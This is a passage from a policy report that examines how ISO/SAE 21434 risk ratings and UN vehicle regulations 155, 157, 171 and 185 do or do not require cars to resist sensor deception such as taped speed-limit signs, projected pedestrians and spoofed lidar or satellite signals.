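The label can also affect how thoroughly anyone checks the result. Annex E of the standard describes four cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which set how rigorous the security work should be. Its example derives the level from impact and attack vector. Breier and Hou report that a physical vector leads to CAL2 for a severe impact and CAL1 for a major one, the lowest level available in each case. A manufacturer could therefore rate the altered sign at 5 using attack potential and then, following another example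 in the same standard, give it the lightest scrutiny available for its impact. A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which was still being published in October 2026, develops these levels and adds a target for how feasible an attack may remain once the protections are in place.

### Treatment and goals

For each threat scenario, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Avoiding the risk here would mean removing the function that lets the car speed up in response to a sign. Reducing it could mean comparing the sign with a map, limiting how much the set speed can jump, or asking the driver to confirm. If the team shares or retains the risk, it records the reasons in a "cybersecurity claim".

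A decision to reduce the risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, which ISO/SAE defines as a concept-level requirement tied to one or more threat scenarios. For this item, the goal might be that an altered sign must not make the car exceed the actual speed limit. More detailed requirements and controls follow from the goal, and validation must later confirm that the goal is adequate and that the vehicle achieves it. The number and kinds of altered signs the car must withstand are a separate problem.

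A manufacturer that assigns a risk value of 5 will almost certainly reduce the risk, while one that assigns a 2 can more easily retain it. If the manufacturer retains the risk, validation will not cover altered signs, because no cybersecurity goal will address them.

Combining ratings can hide the problem further. When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the example in the standard takes the highest feasibility among them. Suppose an attacker can falsify the detected speed limit either through the car's internet connection or with tape, and the team uses the attack-vector approach. The network path's feasibility is high and the tape's is very low, so the scenario has a risk value of 5. The team then closes the network path by adding message authentication. Only the tape remains, so the risk value falls to 2 and the risk appears to be under control. Under the attack-potential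 approach, the value would still be 5, because the tape was always the easier route.

### Where the method fits badly

A road sign carries no digital signature, so a team can list the right asset and then find that its usual cryptographic controls don't protect it. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues list authenticity among the needs of safety messages from other vehicles, but list only integrity for sensor data.

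The remaining controls differ between the two attacks. Varying a lidar's pulse timing is perhaps the closest thing to authentication that a sensor has, but it is only a partial defence because attackers may hide objects instead of adding them. Cameras and radar can also check whether an obstacle is there. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that sign recognition depends mainly on the camera, whereas obstacle detection can combine several sensors. A map helps with permanent speed limits, but it may not include a temporary limit at roadworks, so the car has to act on some signs that the map doesn't show.

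The rating also leaves out scale. One altered sign affects every susceptible car that passes, and cars of the same model often run the same neural network, but neither the five factors of attack potential nor the example matrix includes the number of vehicles affected. Breier and Hou propose an extra input, "leverage", for hardware attacks whose result extends beyond the attacked unit, such as the theft of a key that a whole fleet shares. Their method doesn't cover perception attacks, but the effect of an altered sign likewise extends beyond a single car. The standard lets a company add its own impact categories, so a team could include the number of cars at risk.

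Ratings also go out of date. In the worked example, publishing the method lowers the sum for the altered sign from 24 to 1 and raises the risk value from 3 to 5, although the car hasn't changed. ISO/SAE expects manufacturers to watch for new attack technologies and respond to them. Breier and Hou would go further and normally rate for the follower from the start, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods become available in that time. Smart card evaluators deal with this by rating the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it, a distinction ISO/SAE 21434 does not make.

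Always assuming a follower can overstate feasibility. Published attacks often fail on other cars, as Wang and colleagues found with commercial models, and if a car resists the published attack, the follower has nothing to copy. But a manufacturer can know that its car resists the attack only by testing it. Breier and Hou make the same point about hardware, where a rating of "very low" amounts to a claim of strong resistance, whether or not anyone has checked. They give a design no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it, and for severe cases with wide effects they accept only test results. A rule like that would suit neural networks well, since nobody can judge a network's resistance to tape by looking at its architecture.

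Even attack potential, the most informative of the three approaches, has critics. Breier and Hou cite an industry study by Greiner and others, who found that the method gives inconsistent, often unrealistic results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity in very different ways. For a taped sign, the window could be the minutes needed to apply the tape, the weeks before a road crew notices it, or the second or two in which a passing camera reads the sign. In earlier work on machine-learning models for automated driving, Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

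### Published ratings of perception attacks

*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest set of ratings. It applies criteria from ISO/SAE 21434 to several dozen published attacks on cameras, and the physical attacks received every value from 1 to 5. The projected images of Nassi and colleagues got a 5 because the impact was severe and the attack worked from a distance without inside knowledge of the car, although it required expertise and specialized equipment. Stickers on stop signs, from a 2018 study by Eykholt and others, got a 2.

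That 2 differs from the 5 for a taped speed-limit sign in the worked example mainly because of the choice of attacker. Kühr and colleagues rated each attack as the researchers had performed it, and Eykholt's team had expert knowledge and full access to the neural network it was attacking. Someone who copies the attack by printing the same stickers needs neither, provided the target network is similar. Kühr and colleagues also changed the method by leaving out elapsed time, measuring the window of opportunity as the distance between attacker and victim, and replacing the example matrix with their own formula. Their values are useful for comparing camera attacks, but they don't predict what a manufacturer's TARA would produce.

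The 2026 assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues is less fine-grained but covers treatment as well. It uses the words low, medium and high in place of numbers:

| Threat to camera-based perception | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted object placed in the scene | Medium | High | Reduce: robust training, detection |
| Sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium | High | Reduce: physical robustness, adversarial training |
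| Manipulated images in the training data | High | High | Reduce: monitoring of the dataset |
| Slow output that delays planning | Low | Low | Accept and monitor |

Pavlitska and colleagues rated the sticker attack's feasibility as medium because the attacker needs "physical proximity". An attack-vector rating would make it very low for the same reason. They evidently didn't think that having to walk up to a vehicle makes an attack nearly impossible, and for a sticker that seems the better judgement. However, they rated a generic perception module, so their result can't show how any particular car would fare. They also cite Ghosh and others, who applied TARA to vehicle perception in 2023 and included attacks on traffic signs, and Grosse and Alahi, who assessed AI security risks in driving in 2024 but didn't complete a full TARA.

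Most of the treatments in the table change how engineers train and monitor the neural network, and those engineers will need to know which altered signs and stickers to train against.

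## Does UN Regulation No. 155 cover deception of sensors?

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, so it is the existing rule most likely to make them consider altered signs, projected images and false lidar returns. Its general clauses are arguably broad enough to cover all three, but approval authorities rely heavily on its list of specific threats, which includes none of them.

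WP.29 adopted the regulation in June 2020. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

### Two certificates

A manufacturer needs one certificate for the company and another for each vehicle type. Before issuing the company certificate, an authority audits the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS), its processes for identifying and treating risks, testing vehicles and responding to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the period after production, which lasts until no vehicle of the type is still in operation. The company certificate is valid for up to three years.

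To approve a vehicle type, the authority or its technical service checks the documents for that type and tests a sample vehicle. A perception attack could come up at this stage or in the CSMS audit. The CSMS auditor could ask how the company would learn of a newly published attack on its vehicles' cameras. The assessor of the vehicle type could ask whether the risk assessment for the model includes such attacks, and what the company did about them.

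### The general clauses

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It does not define "cyber threat", but it defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. Neither definition mentions software, networks or access to the vehicle.

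The main duty is in paragraph 7.3.3, which requires the manufacturer to identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover how those elements interact with each other and with external systems, and it must consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". An authority must refuse approval if the assessment is not exhaustive, and the refusal clause gives omitting an Annex 5 threat as an example. A manufacturer that omits a listed threat therefore has no defence, but altered signs are not listed, so a manufacturer that leaves them out can still argue that they were not a relevant risk.

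Paragraph 7.3.4 requires "proportionate mitigations" for the risks in the manufacturer's own assessment. These must include the relevant mitigations in Annex 5. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one. So a manufacturer that has recognised altered signs as a risk needing treatment can't satisfy this paragraph with encryption that doesn't address them.

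Paragraph 7.3.6 also requires the manufacturer to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval, but it sets no number of tests and no pass mark. It covers only measures that the manufacturer has implemented, so a manufacturer that has decided it needs no measure against altered signs does not have to test for them. The authority tests a sample of the documented measures to check that they are present, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated high. A taped sign can get a very low feasibility rating on two of the three scales in ISO/SAE 21434, which would make it unlikely to be sampled.

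After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for new attacks and vulnerabilities, partly by analysing data and logs from vehicles on the road. At least once a year, it must report the results and confirm that its mitigations still work. The authority can order the company to fix a mitigation that has become ineffective, and can withdraw the CSMS certificate if the response is inadequate. If perception attacks count as cyber-attacks, a published result like McAfee's belongs in the annual report. Vehicle logs would be less useful for detecting these attacks, because a car that misreads a sign records what looks like an ordinary speed limit.

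### The closest entries in Annex 5

Part A of the annex lists threats and examples, Part B lists mitigations in the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's servers. The annex calls Part A a "baseline". It contains no reference to cameras, lidar, radar, road signs, machine learning or adversarial examples. A few entries come close:

| Entry | Threat | Main listed mitigation |
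|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofed messages, such as those from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 20.3, 20.4 | Circumventing monitoring systems; falsifying driving data such as mileage or speed | Access control for data and code |
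| 32.1 | Adding or replacing hardware; manipulating what a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorized access |

Entry 6.1 fits altered road signs poorly, although a sign that anyone can reach with a roll of tape is an untrusted source of information. The entry belongs to a group of threats to communication channels, and its mitigation assumes a message that the vehicle can authenticate, whereas a camera receives reflected light. Authenticating the link from the camera to the computer can show that the image was not changed in transit, but not that the sign itself is correct.

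The wording of entry 16.3 is ambiguous. If "short range wireless" describes only the systems, the entry covers interference with any sensor, including a laser aimed at a lidar. If it also describes the sensors, the entry covers only devices that communicate by radio, such as a wireless tyre-pressure sensor. The heading above the entry supports the second interpretation, since it concerns manipulation of a vehicle's connectivity. The mitigation also supports it, because controls on remote access can stop someone logging in to a vehicle but can't stop its camera from registering a projected pedestrian.

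Entries 20.3 and 20.4 mainly concern people who falsify a vehicle's records, for example to hide its mileage. The mitigation table adds a note that comparing data from several sources could help against manipulated sensor readings or transmissions. This would include checking a sensor against a map or a second sensor. It is the only measure in the annex that would clearly help against a perception attack. But the note applies to entries about falsified records, and it uses "could" where most of the other mitigations use "shall".

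Entry 32.1 comes closest to covering sensor deception. Its last example is a magnet used to tamper with the gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which measures magnetic fields. The attacker doesn't have to break into the vehicle's software, because the magnet changes the field itself and the sensor accurately reports a misleading field. A projected image deceives a camera in much the same way. However, the magnet is on the vehicle while the image is on the road, and the entry appears under the heading "Physical manipulation of systems". The mitigation is to prevent unauthorized access, which might protect a gearbox but can't protect a road sign on a public street.

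### Two readings of the regulation

On the narrow reading, the regulation concerns electronic intrusion. It defines cyber security in terms of threats *to* electronic components, and tape on a sign does nothing to the camera. Most of the annex deals with servers, messages, software updates, ports and data, and most of its mitigations are forms of authentication or access control. If the drafters had meant to cover fooled cameras, they would presumably have included an example, since researchers had published attacks on traffic-sign recognition and lidar before WP.29 adopted the text. *Automotive Imaging Systems*, from the industry group MIPI Alliance, applies the regulation to cameras by citing two conventional security problems, unauthorized or substituted hardware and unauthorized access to images.

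The broad reading relies on the general clauses. A manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk", which would add little if the annex were a complete list. The regulation defines cyber security to include protecting the vehicle's *functions*, and an altered sign can subvert the function of keeping to the speed limit. The magnet example shows that the drafters were willing to include an attack on a measurement. The regulation also requires authorities to have staff with knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 SOTIF specification, as an example. It would be odd to expect assessors to know about misperception and then treat it as outside their job. ENISA's view that such attacks are a security problem also supports the broad reading, although it does not bind an approval authority.

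As with ISO/SAE 21434, the broad reading is most convincing for false lidar returns. It would be hard to defend a risk assessment that included a magnet on a gearbox but ignored a laser aimed at a lidar. A projected pedestrian is a less clear case, because only the interpretation of the image is wrong. The altered speed-limit sign is the weakest case, because the attacker sends nothing to the vehicle and changes only an object that its sensors would have detected anyway. An authority could still call it a relevant risk, especially for a vehicle that changes speed without the driver's confirmation, but a manufacturer would have a reasonable argument against it.

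Even if an authority interprets the regulation as covering sensor deception, it has limited power to require that vehicles resist it. The manufacturer must consider the risk, but may rate it as small and conclude that no mitigation is proportionate. The regulation sets no minimum number of altered signs that a vehicle must read correctly.

### What authorities check

WP.29 also maintains an Interpretation Document, which explains the purpose of each paragraph of the regulation and what evidence a manufacturer might provide. WP.29 has updated it several times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an update in June 2022 to reflect the published version of ISO/SAE 21434, and another in June 2023 to include the results of workshops among approval authorities.

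Italy's approval authority, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, has published the method it uses in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). The document contains a checklist that restates the Interpretation Document as it stood that summer. Parts of the checklist support the broad reading. Critical elements "may be elements contributing to vehicle safety", which fits a camera used for automatic braking. The manufacturer must be able to justify treating an element as critical or not. The checklist also includes conferences among the suggested sources for identifying risks, and researchers present many of their perception attacks there.

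Other parts let the manufacturer leave some threats unmitigated. It may rate a threat from Annex 5 as "not relevant" or "negligible", and may argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation. The same must then be acceptable for threats that Annex 5 doesn't list. The manufacturer may also base its case on assumptions about external systems. For example, it could record an assumption that the road authority keeps signs in good order. An assessor could challenge this assumption, but only if they knew enough about attacks on cameras.

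The checklist also refers assessors to Annex 5 for examining the risk assessment, and the instructions on physical tests call for particular attention to it. This probably matters more than what paragraph 7.3.3 could cover in theory. An assessor who works through the annex entry by entry will ask about diagnostic ports, debug connections and cryptographic keys, but no entry will lead them to ask about tape on a sign.

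The technical service also has little time for questions beyond the list. The Italian procedure allows at most three days to review the documents, three days for the on-site assessment and two days to repeat tests. The cybersecurity expert needs five years' experience in a technical service and at least 40 hours' training on Regulation No. 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The required qualifications do not mention SOTIF or machine learning. The technical service repeats tests that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has already run, and chooses them after studying the risk analysis and the earlier results. If nobody tested altered signs during development, there is no such test to repeat.

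The scoring also allows a vehicle to pass with gaps in its assessment. For a vehicle type, the assessor gives each of eight requirements 0, 1 or 2 points. The vehicle passes if no score is 0 and the average is at least 1.7, or at least 14 points out of 16. A vehicle could therefore pass even if its risk assessment scored 1 because it left out the cameras, as long as no more than one other requirement scored 1.

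It is hard to tell whether other authorities are stricter. The regulation requires each authority to describe its methods to the others, but not to the public. These descriptions, which include the minimum performance the authority expects for each requirement, are shared through a secure database called DETA. If one authority objects to another's method and the two can't agree, GRVA must adopt a common interpretation that every authority then has to apply. A single authority could use this process to raise the question of perception attacks. Until then, two authorities could treat the same omission differently, and a manufacturer can choose which authority to apply to.

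### The dispute over satellite navigation

The examples in the annex can have more influence than their legal status suggests. In 2022 and 2023 SAE International, the engineers' association, objected to the words "GNSS messages" in entry 4.1. GNSS (global navigation satellite system) is the general term for GPS, the EU's Galileo and similar services. An attacker can broadcast fake satellite signals that make a receiver compute the wrong position. The listed mitigation is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". The obvious way to do this for satellite signals is to check a cryptographic signature, which few if any vehicles could do at the time.

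SAE first raised the issue at GRVA in May 2022 and made formal proposals that July. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that the vehicle manufacturers' and suppliers' associations commented on the proposals in September, and that GRVA passed the matter to its cybersecurity group. SAE was not satisfied with the group's review and in January 2023 asked GRVA to reconsider.

Experts at that session, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), debated the effect of naming cryptographic authentication as an example. SAE's expert accepted that it might be a good solution but wanted it left out until it was in wide use in production. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, confirmed that the technology was not yet deployed. The British expert thought there was a misunderstanding, because the regulation did not mandate any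 technology. The American expert pointed out that the annex left out alternatives that could perform equally well. SAE's expert agreed that the text did not mandate any technology, but warned that an example may become a requirement in practice. The expert said this had already happened to a Tier 2 supplier, a company that supplies a manufacturer's direct suppliers.

Paragraph 7.3.4 lets a manufacturer replace a listed mitigation with another appropriate one. But the manufacturer would then have to explain the choice to an authority, and it is easier to pass the listed wording down the supply chain as a contract term. A small supplier is poorly placed to argue with its customer about what an annex means.

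SAE did not get the example removed. At the same January session, GRVA adopted a supplement from its own cybersecurity group that reworded the spoofing examples. GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29 approved it in June 2023 by 35 votes to none, and it entered into force on 5 January 2024. The supplement replaced a reference to one radio standard for vehicles driving in convoy with a more general reference to messages that vehicles use to announce their presence and coordinate manoeuvres. It kept "GNSS messages" as an example, with the same mitigation.

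Receivers can now meet part of the requirement. Galileo's authentication service, which began on 24 July 2025 according to Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo. But EUSPA, the EU's space agency, cautions that the resulting position still can't be considered authenticated, because the receiver also uses distance measurements that it has not verified. It calculates each distance from the time a signal takes to arrive, so an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can shift the calculated position without altering any message. EUSPA recommends additional checks.

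Lidar has the same weakness, because it also relies on timing. Authentication can show who wrote a message but not, by itself, that a physical measurement is true, and perception consists almost entirely of such measurements. Adding "altered road signs" to entry 4.1 would therefore accomplish little without also adding a different kind of mitigation to the annex, such as a stronger version of the note on correlating data.

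The dispute suggests that such an addition would get manufacturers' attention, even if it were only an example. If SAE opposed an example because the defence against it was not yet in wide use, manufacturers would probably raise the same objection to adversarial examples, for which no complete defence exists. The answer would be that a risk assessment should include risks that nobody can yet eliminate, because a manufacturer can still restrict the function or make the car ask the driver.

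### The 2026 proposals

The 2026 proposals to amend the regulation address other problems. Papers from the spring, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, deal with vehicles that one company builds and another converts, such as a van that becomes an ambulance. The cybersecurity group would exempt some added equipment from further assessment if its own cyber risk is negligible or if it connects to the vehicle only for power. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed requiring the same authority to issue the CSMS certificate and approve the vehicle type, which would let it assess the company and the vehicle together. Germany separately asked what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens to those duties if the manufacturer stops operating. That question matters for perception because an attack that works on an old camera may appear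 years after production ends.

The United Kingdom has also drafted a concept for approving components and separate units on their own. Japan asked whether this could include electronic control units that are already part of the original vehicle. The concept is built on the current requirements and does not add a test for false lidar returns. But if these approvals extended to sensors, an authority examining a lidar would have an opportunity to ask about such returns.

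Another British proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), would amend Annex 5 to cover the operators of automated vehicles. The regulation covers risks from suppliers, but an operator is a customer, and someone who hacked an operator's workstation might send unauthorized requests to its vehicles. The United Kingdom wants to add this threat and its mitigations to the tables rather than rely on the words "any other relevant risk". The same approach would work for sensor deception, and the United Kingdom's view that the operator threat needs its own entry suggests that the general words may not be enough in practice.

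None of the amendments on the agenda for GRVA's session of 14 to 18 September 2026 concerned sensor deception. UNECE's *Ordre du jour provisoire de la vingt-sixième session* (2026) lists four proposals affecting Regulation No. 155, on its scope, the Interpretation Document, software identification and the rule about a single authority. It lists artificial intelligence as a separate item.

The cybersecurity group did not mention AI in the terms of reference it revised in May 2023. Its co-chair explained that the group had not identified any AI-specific work to deliver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA*. WP.29 has a separate informal group on AI, but on 2 September 2026 that group was still arguing over which draft of its reference document to use. The United States formally objected that day to the version that most of the other experts preferred,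 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

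## What do the UN rules on automated driving demand of perception?

The UN rules on automated driving set out what a vehicle must detect and how it must behave, so a car that brakes hard for a projected pedestrian could breach them even if nobody classifies the projection as a cyber-attack. UN Regulation No. 155, by contrast, lets the manufacturer argue that deceived sensors are not a relevant risk. The automated driving rules are No. 157 on automated lane keeping (level 3), No. 171 on driver control assistance (level 2), and No. 185 on automated driving systems in general (level 3 and above). No. 185 has a counterpart for countries outside the 1958 agreement, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

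### No. 157: automated lane keeping

Regulation No. 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. It covers systems that drive by themselves on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the original text in the Official Journal of the European Union, capped their speed at 60 km/h. Later amendments raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

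Paragraph 7.1 requires the vehicle to determine the road geometry, the lane markings and the movement of traffic across its own lane and the lanes on either side. Under the same paragraph, a system that drives at up to 60 km/h must detect at least 46 metres ahead, and faster systems need a longer range. It also requires the manufacturer to show that wear and ageing won't reduce performance below the minimum. These duties concern the sensors' range and field of view, so a lidar that detects real cars at 46 metres satisfies them even if a laser can make it report a car that isn't there.

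The manufacturer needs strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' detection range. The system might stay off, slow the car or hand control back to the driver. It must also check itself for failures and confirm its performance, for example by having detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started. When the system can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt.

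This should work well against jamming, but spoofing can leave the range intact, so the self-check may find nothing wrong.

Another clause under paragraph 7.1 comes closer to a duty to withstand deception. Under it, a "single perception malfunction without failure" should not cause a hazardous event, and the manufacturer must demonstrate its design strategy to the technical service. "Without failure" means that the components are working, as in the hazards SOTIF covers. The clause doesn't specify the cause of the malfunction, so an authority could apply it to false lidar returns. A manufacturer whose car checks its lidar against a camera before braking would have a good case that it complies.

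But the clause uses "should", which is weaker than the "shall" in most of the regulation. It also covers only a single malfunction, so it leaves out an attack that causes two by feeding matching false signals to the camera and the lidar. A manufacturer could also argue that the clause covers only chance errors, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle.

A stricter check for phantom obstacles can also conflict with the duty to avoid real pedestrians. The regulation requires the car to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses slowly in front of it, even though pedestrians are barred from these roads. If the car waits for radar to confirm what the camera sees, it will brake for fewer projected images but may react too late to a real person whom the radar detects poorly. The pedestrian requirement is specific, whereas an authority that objected to unnecessary braking would probably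 have to rely on the general duty to be free of unreasonable risk.

The cybersecurity clause in section 9 requires that cyber-attacks, cyber threats and vulnerabilities not adversely affect the system's effectiveness. The manufacturer proves this by complying with Regulation No. 155. The requirement is broad enough to include a fooled camera, but No. 155's coverage of perception attacks is disputed. A manufacturer with a valid No. 155 approval has the required evidence even if its risk assessment did not cover the cameras.

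Annex 4, on the audit of the safety concept, gives an assessor more grounds to ask about deception. It defines operational safety to include hazards from false or missed detections. Its list of points to inspect includes "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", intentional tampering with the system, and cyber-attacks that affect safety. The manufacturer can use its No. 155 analysis to cover the cyber-attacks. Taping over a speed-limit sign isn't tampering with the system, but it makes the car misunderstand its environment, so an assessor could ask about altered signs. The system must also obey local traffic rules. Tape on a sign doesn't change the legal limit, so on a strict reading, a car that speeds because of the tape has broken the regulation.

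The latest proposed amendments would not change any of this. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026, GRVA supported a British and German proposal to align No. 157 with No. 171 on keeping a manufacturer's safety management system compliant. The industry proposed clarifying what happens when a system can be active in several territories.

### No. 171: the driver as safeguard

Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches the road. It sets technology-neutral minimum requirements for level 2 systems, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It also allows functions that the older steering regulation, No. 79, did not.

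A system must detect and respond to its surroundings as far as its intended functionality requires, within boundaries that the manufacturer declares. A system that only follows a lane therefore needs to detect less than one that changes lanes by itself. A system must also detect failures that affect its safe operation, including non-electrical ones such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. As with No. 157, this duty clearly applies to a camera covered in mud, but it doesn't apply to a clean camera pointed at a projected image.

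The manufacturer must also present a safety concept describing the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, both with and without a fault. Deception falls under the no-fault case. An assessor can therefore ask what the car does when it misreads a sign, but the manufacturer can answer that the driver will notice and intervene. That answer is weaker for sudden braking, which leaves the driver little time to override the system.

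### The legal status of No. 185 and GTR No. 26

WP.29 adopted the new rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object to the Secretary-General within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force on the date of its adoption, except in countries that had objected or had given notice that they would not apply it from that date.

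The notification, which is the formal legal act, contradicts the much shorter estimate of roughly one month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

GTR No. 26 is not binding by itself. It comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the drafts, calls such regulations non-binding templates that each country must decide whether and how to implement. A country that voted for the template must put it through its own rule-making process, which can end without a rule. At GRVA in January 2026, the Chinese representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

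UN Regulation No. 185 and the GTR share their technical content. No. 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and it provides for type approval. The GTR can also be used with self-certification.

### What the new rules require of an automated driving system

No. 185 has few fixed tests. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That argument includes perception because the system performs the whole driving task.

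Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, summarised the draft's requirements in comments to NHTSA. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, obey traffic rules and prevent collisions in nominal, critical and failure situations. When it can't continue, it must move to a low-risk state, normally a safe stop.

Sensor failure comes under the last of these situations. The rules distinguish systems that can ask a person to take over (ADSF-1) from those that can't (ADSF-2). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company, explains that an ADSF-1 system must verify that the person is ready and stop by itself if nobody responds. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in April 2026 SAE International proposed guidance on paragraph 6.1.5.4.1 to clarify that both kinds of system must aim to stop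 in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain. In February, China had submitted a separate proposal for guidance on sensor failures.

These fallbacks all work only if the system detects that something is wrong, which it won't do if it has classified a false obstacle as real. The fallback might even worsen the effects of the deception if the car treats the road as blocked and stops in a live lane.

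The duties about other people's behaviour are a more promising basis for covering attacks. AUTOCRYPT describes the safety objective as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. Inside Global Tech expects authorities to audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After McAfee's test in 2020, it is hard to argue that nobody could foresee a taped speed-limit sign. A manufacturer might argue that such tampering is too rare to include, but this becomes less convincing each time someone repeats the trick on a public road. It might also argue that it couldn't have prevented the particular misreading, but this fails if a map or a limit on sudden speed changes would have stopped the car accelerating.

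Scenarios that list the behaviour of road users would probably miss whoever applied the tape, since that person may have left hours before the car arrives. A dispute in May 2026 over who counts as an "other road user" shows how much can depend on such lists. Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition in paragraph 2.21. GRVA's experts noted that Annex 5 already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts agreed to examine the proposal further. Annex 5 would also be a natural place to include an altered sign or a projected figure, although these are features of the scene and not road users.

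On cybersecurity, AUTOCRYPT describes the new framework as consistent with the principles of No. 155 and its companion on software updates, No. 156. If an authority treats No. 155 approval as sufficient proof, the uncertainty about how No. 155 covers sensors also applies to No. 185. The GTR has another difficulty, because the United States and China don't apply No. 155 and would have to rely on their own rules.

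### The safety management system and the safety case

The safety management system covers the company's processes throughout the life of the automated driving system, and resembles the CSMS in No. 155. An authority can look at how the company sets its safety policy, trains the people who make safety decisions, and passes on information about new hazards. A company that learns of a published attack on its cameras should have a way to tell the engineers responsible for perception.

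The draft guidance connects these processes to the standards on functional safety and SOTIF. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would confirm the Chinese standards GB/T 34590 (functional safety) and GB/T 43267 (SOTIF) as references for implementing paragraph 8.1.5.1 on the safety policy. This connection gives assessors a reason to examine misperception, but a safety team that follows ISO 21448 may still leave deliberate deception to the team responsible for Regulation No. 155.

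The manufacturer also prepares a safety case for each automated driving feature, with evidence from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. If the manufacturer claimed that the car "correctly identifies speed limits within its operational design domain", an assessor would have reason to ask about worn, dirty and altered signs. The assessor can reject a weak answer, but the manufacturer chooses the claims, and a safety case can look complete without mentioning attackers.

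Some simulators give the planning software a finished list of objects, which assumes that perception has already worked. Tests in these simulators can't show whether tape on a sign changes how the car reads it. The rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, so an assessor could reasonably ask whether the simulated camera is realistic enough to reproduce such errors.

Consumer Reports considers the safety case significant but warns that, under self-certification in the United States, it could become an unreviewed self-attestation without independent assessment. Under No. 185, an approval authority reviews the safety case before sale, so whether anyone asks about perception attacks depends partly on that authority's expertise.

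### Which events must a manufacturer report?

Manufacturers must monitor vehicles on the road and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. If a false lidar return led to an injury, the manufacturer would presumably report it as a crash, regardless of the cause. The harder cases are attacks that cause no crash, such as a phantom pedestrian that makes a car brake on an empty street.

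Proposal ADS-21-24 would change the guidance on reportable cybersecurity events. It would replace an earlier draft's "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. An ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the computers that run the vehicle's functions. The proposal would also delete "ADS control channel manipulated" and clarify that reporting must align with No. 155 in countries that apply it.

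The earlier wording almost certainly would not cover a sensor that is fooled but uncompromised. When a camera reads 35 as 85, the control unit is uncompromised because it is running the manufacturer's own software on a genuine image. Manipulation of a "control channel" does not fit either, because that phrase suggests the route by which commands reach the vehicle.

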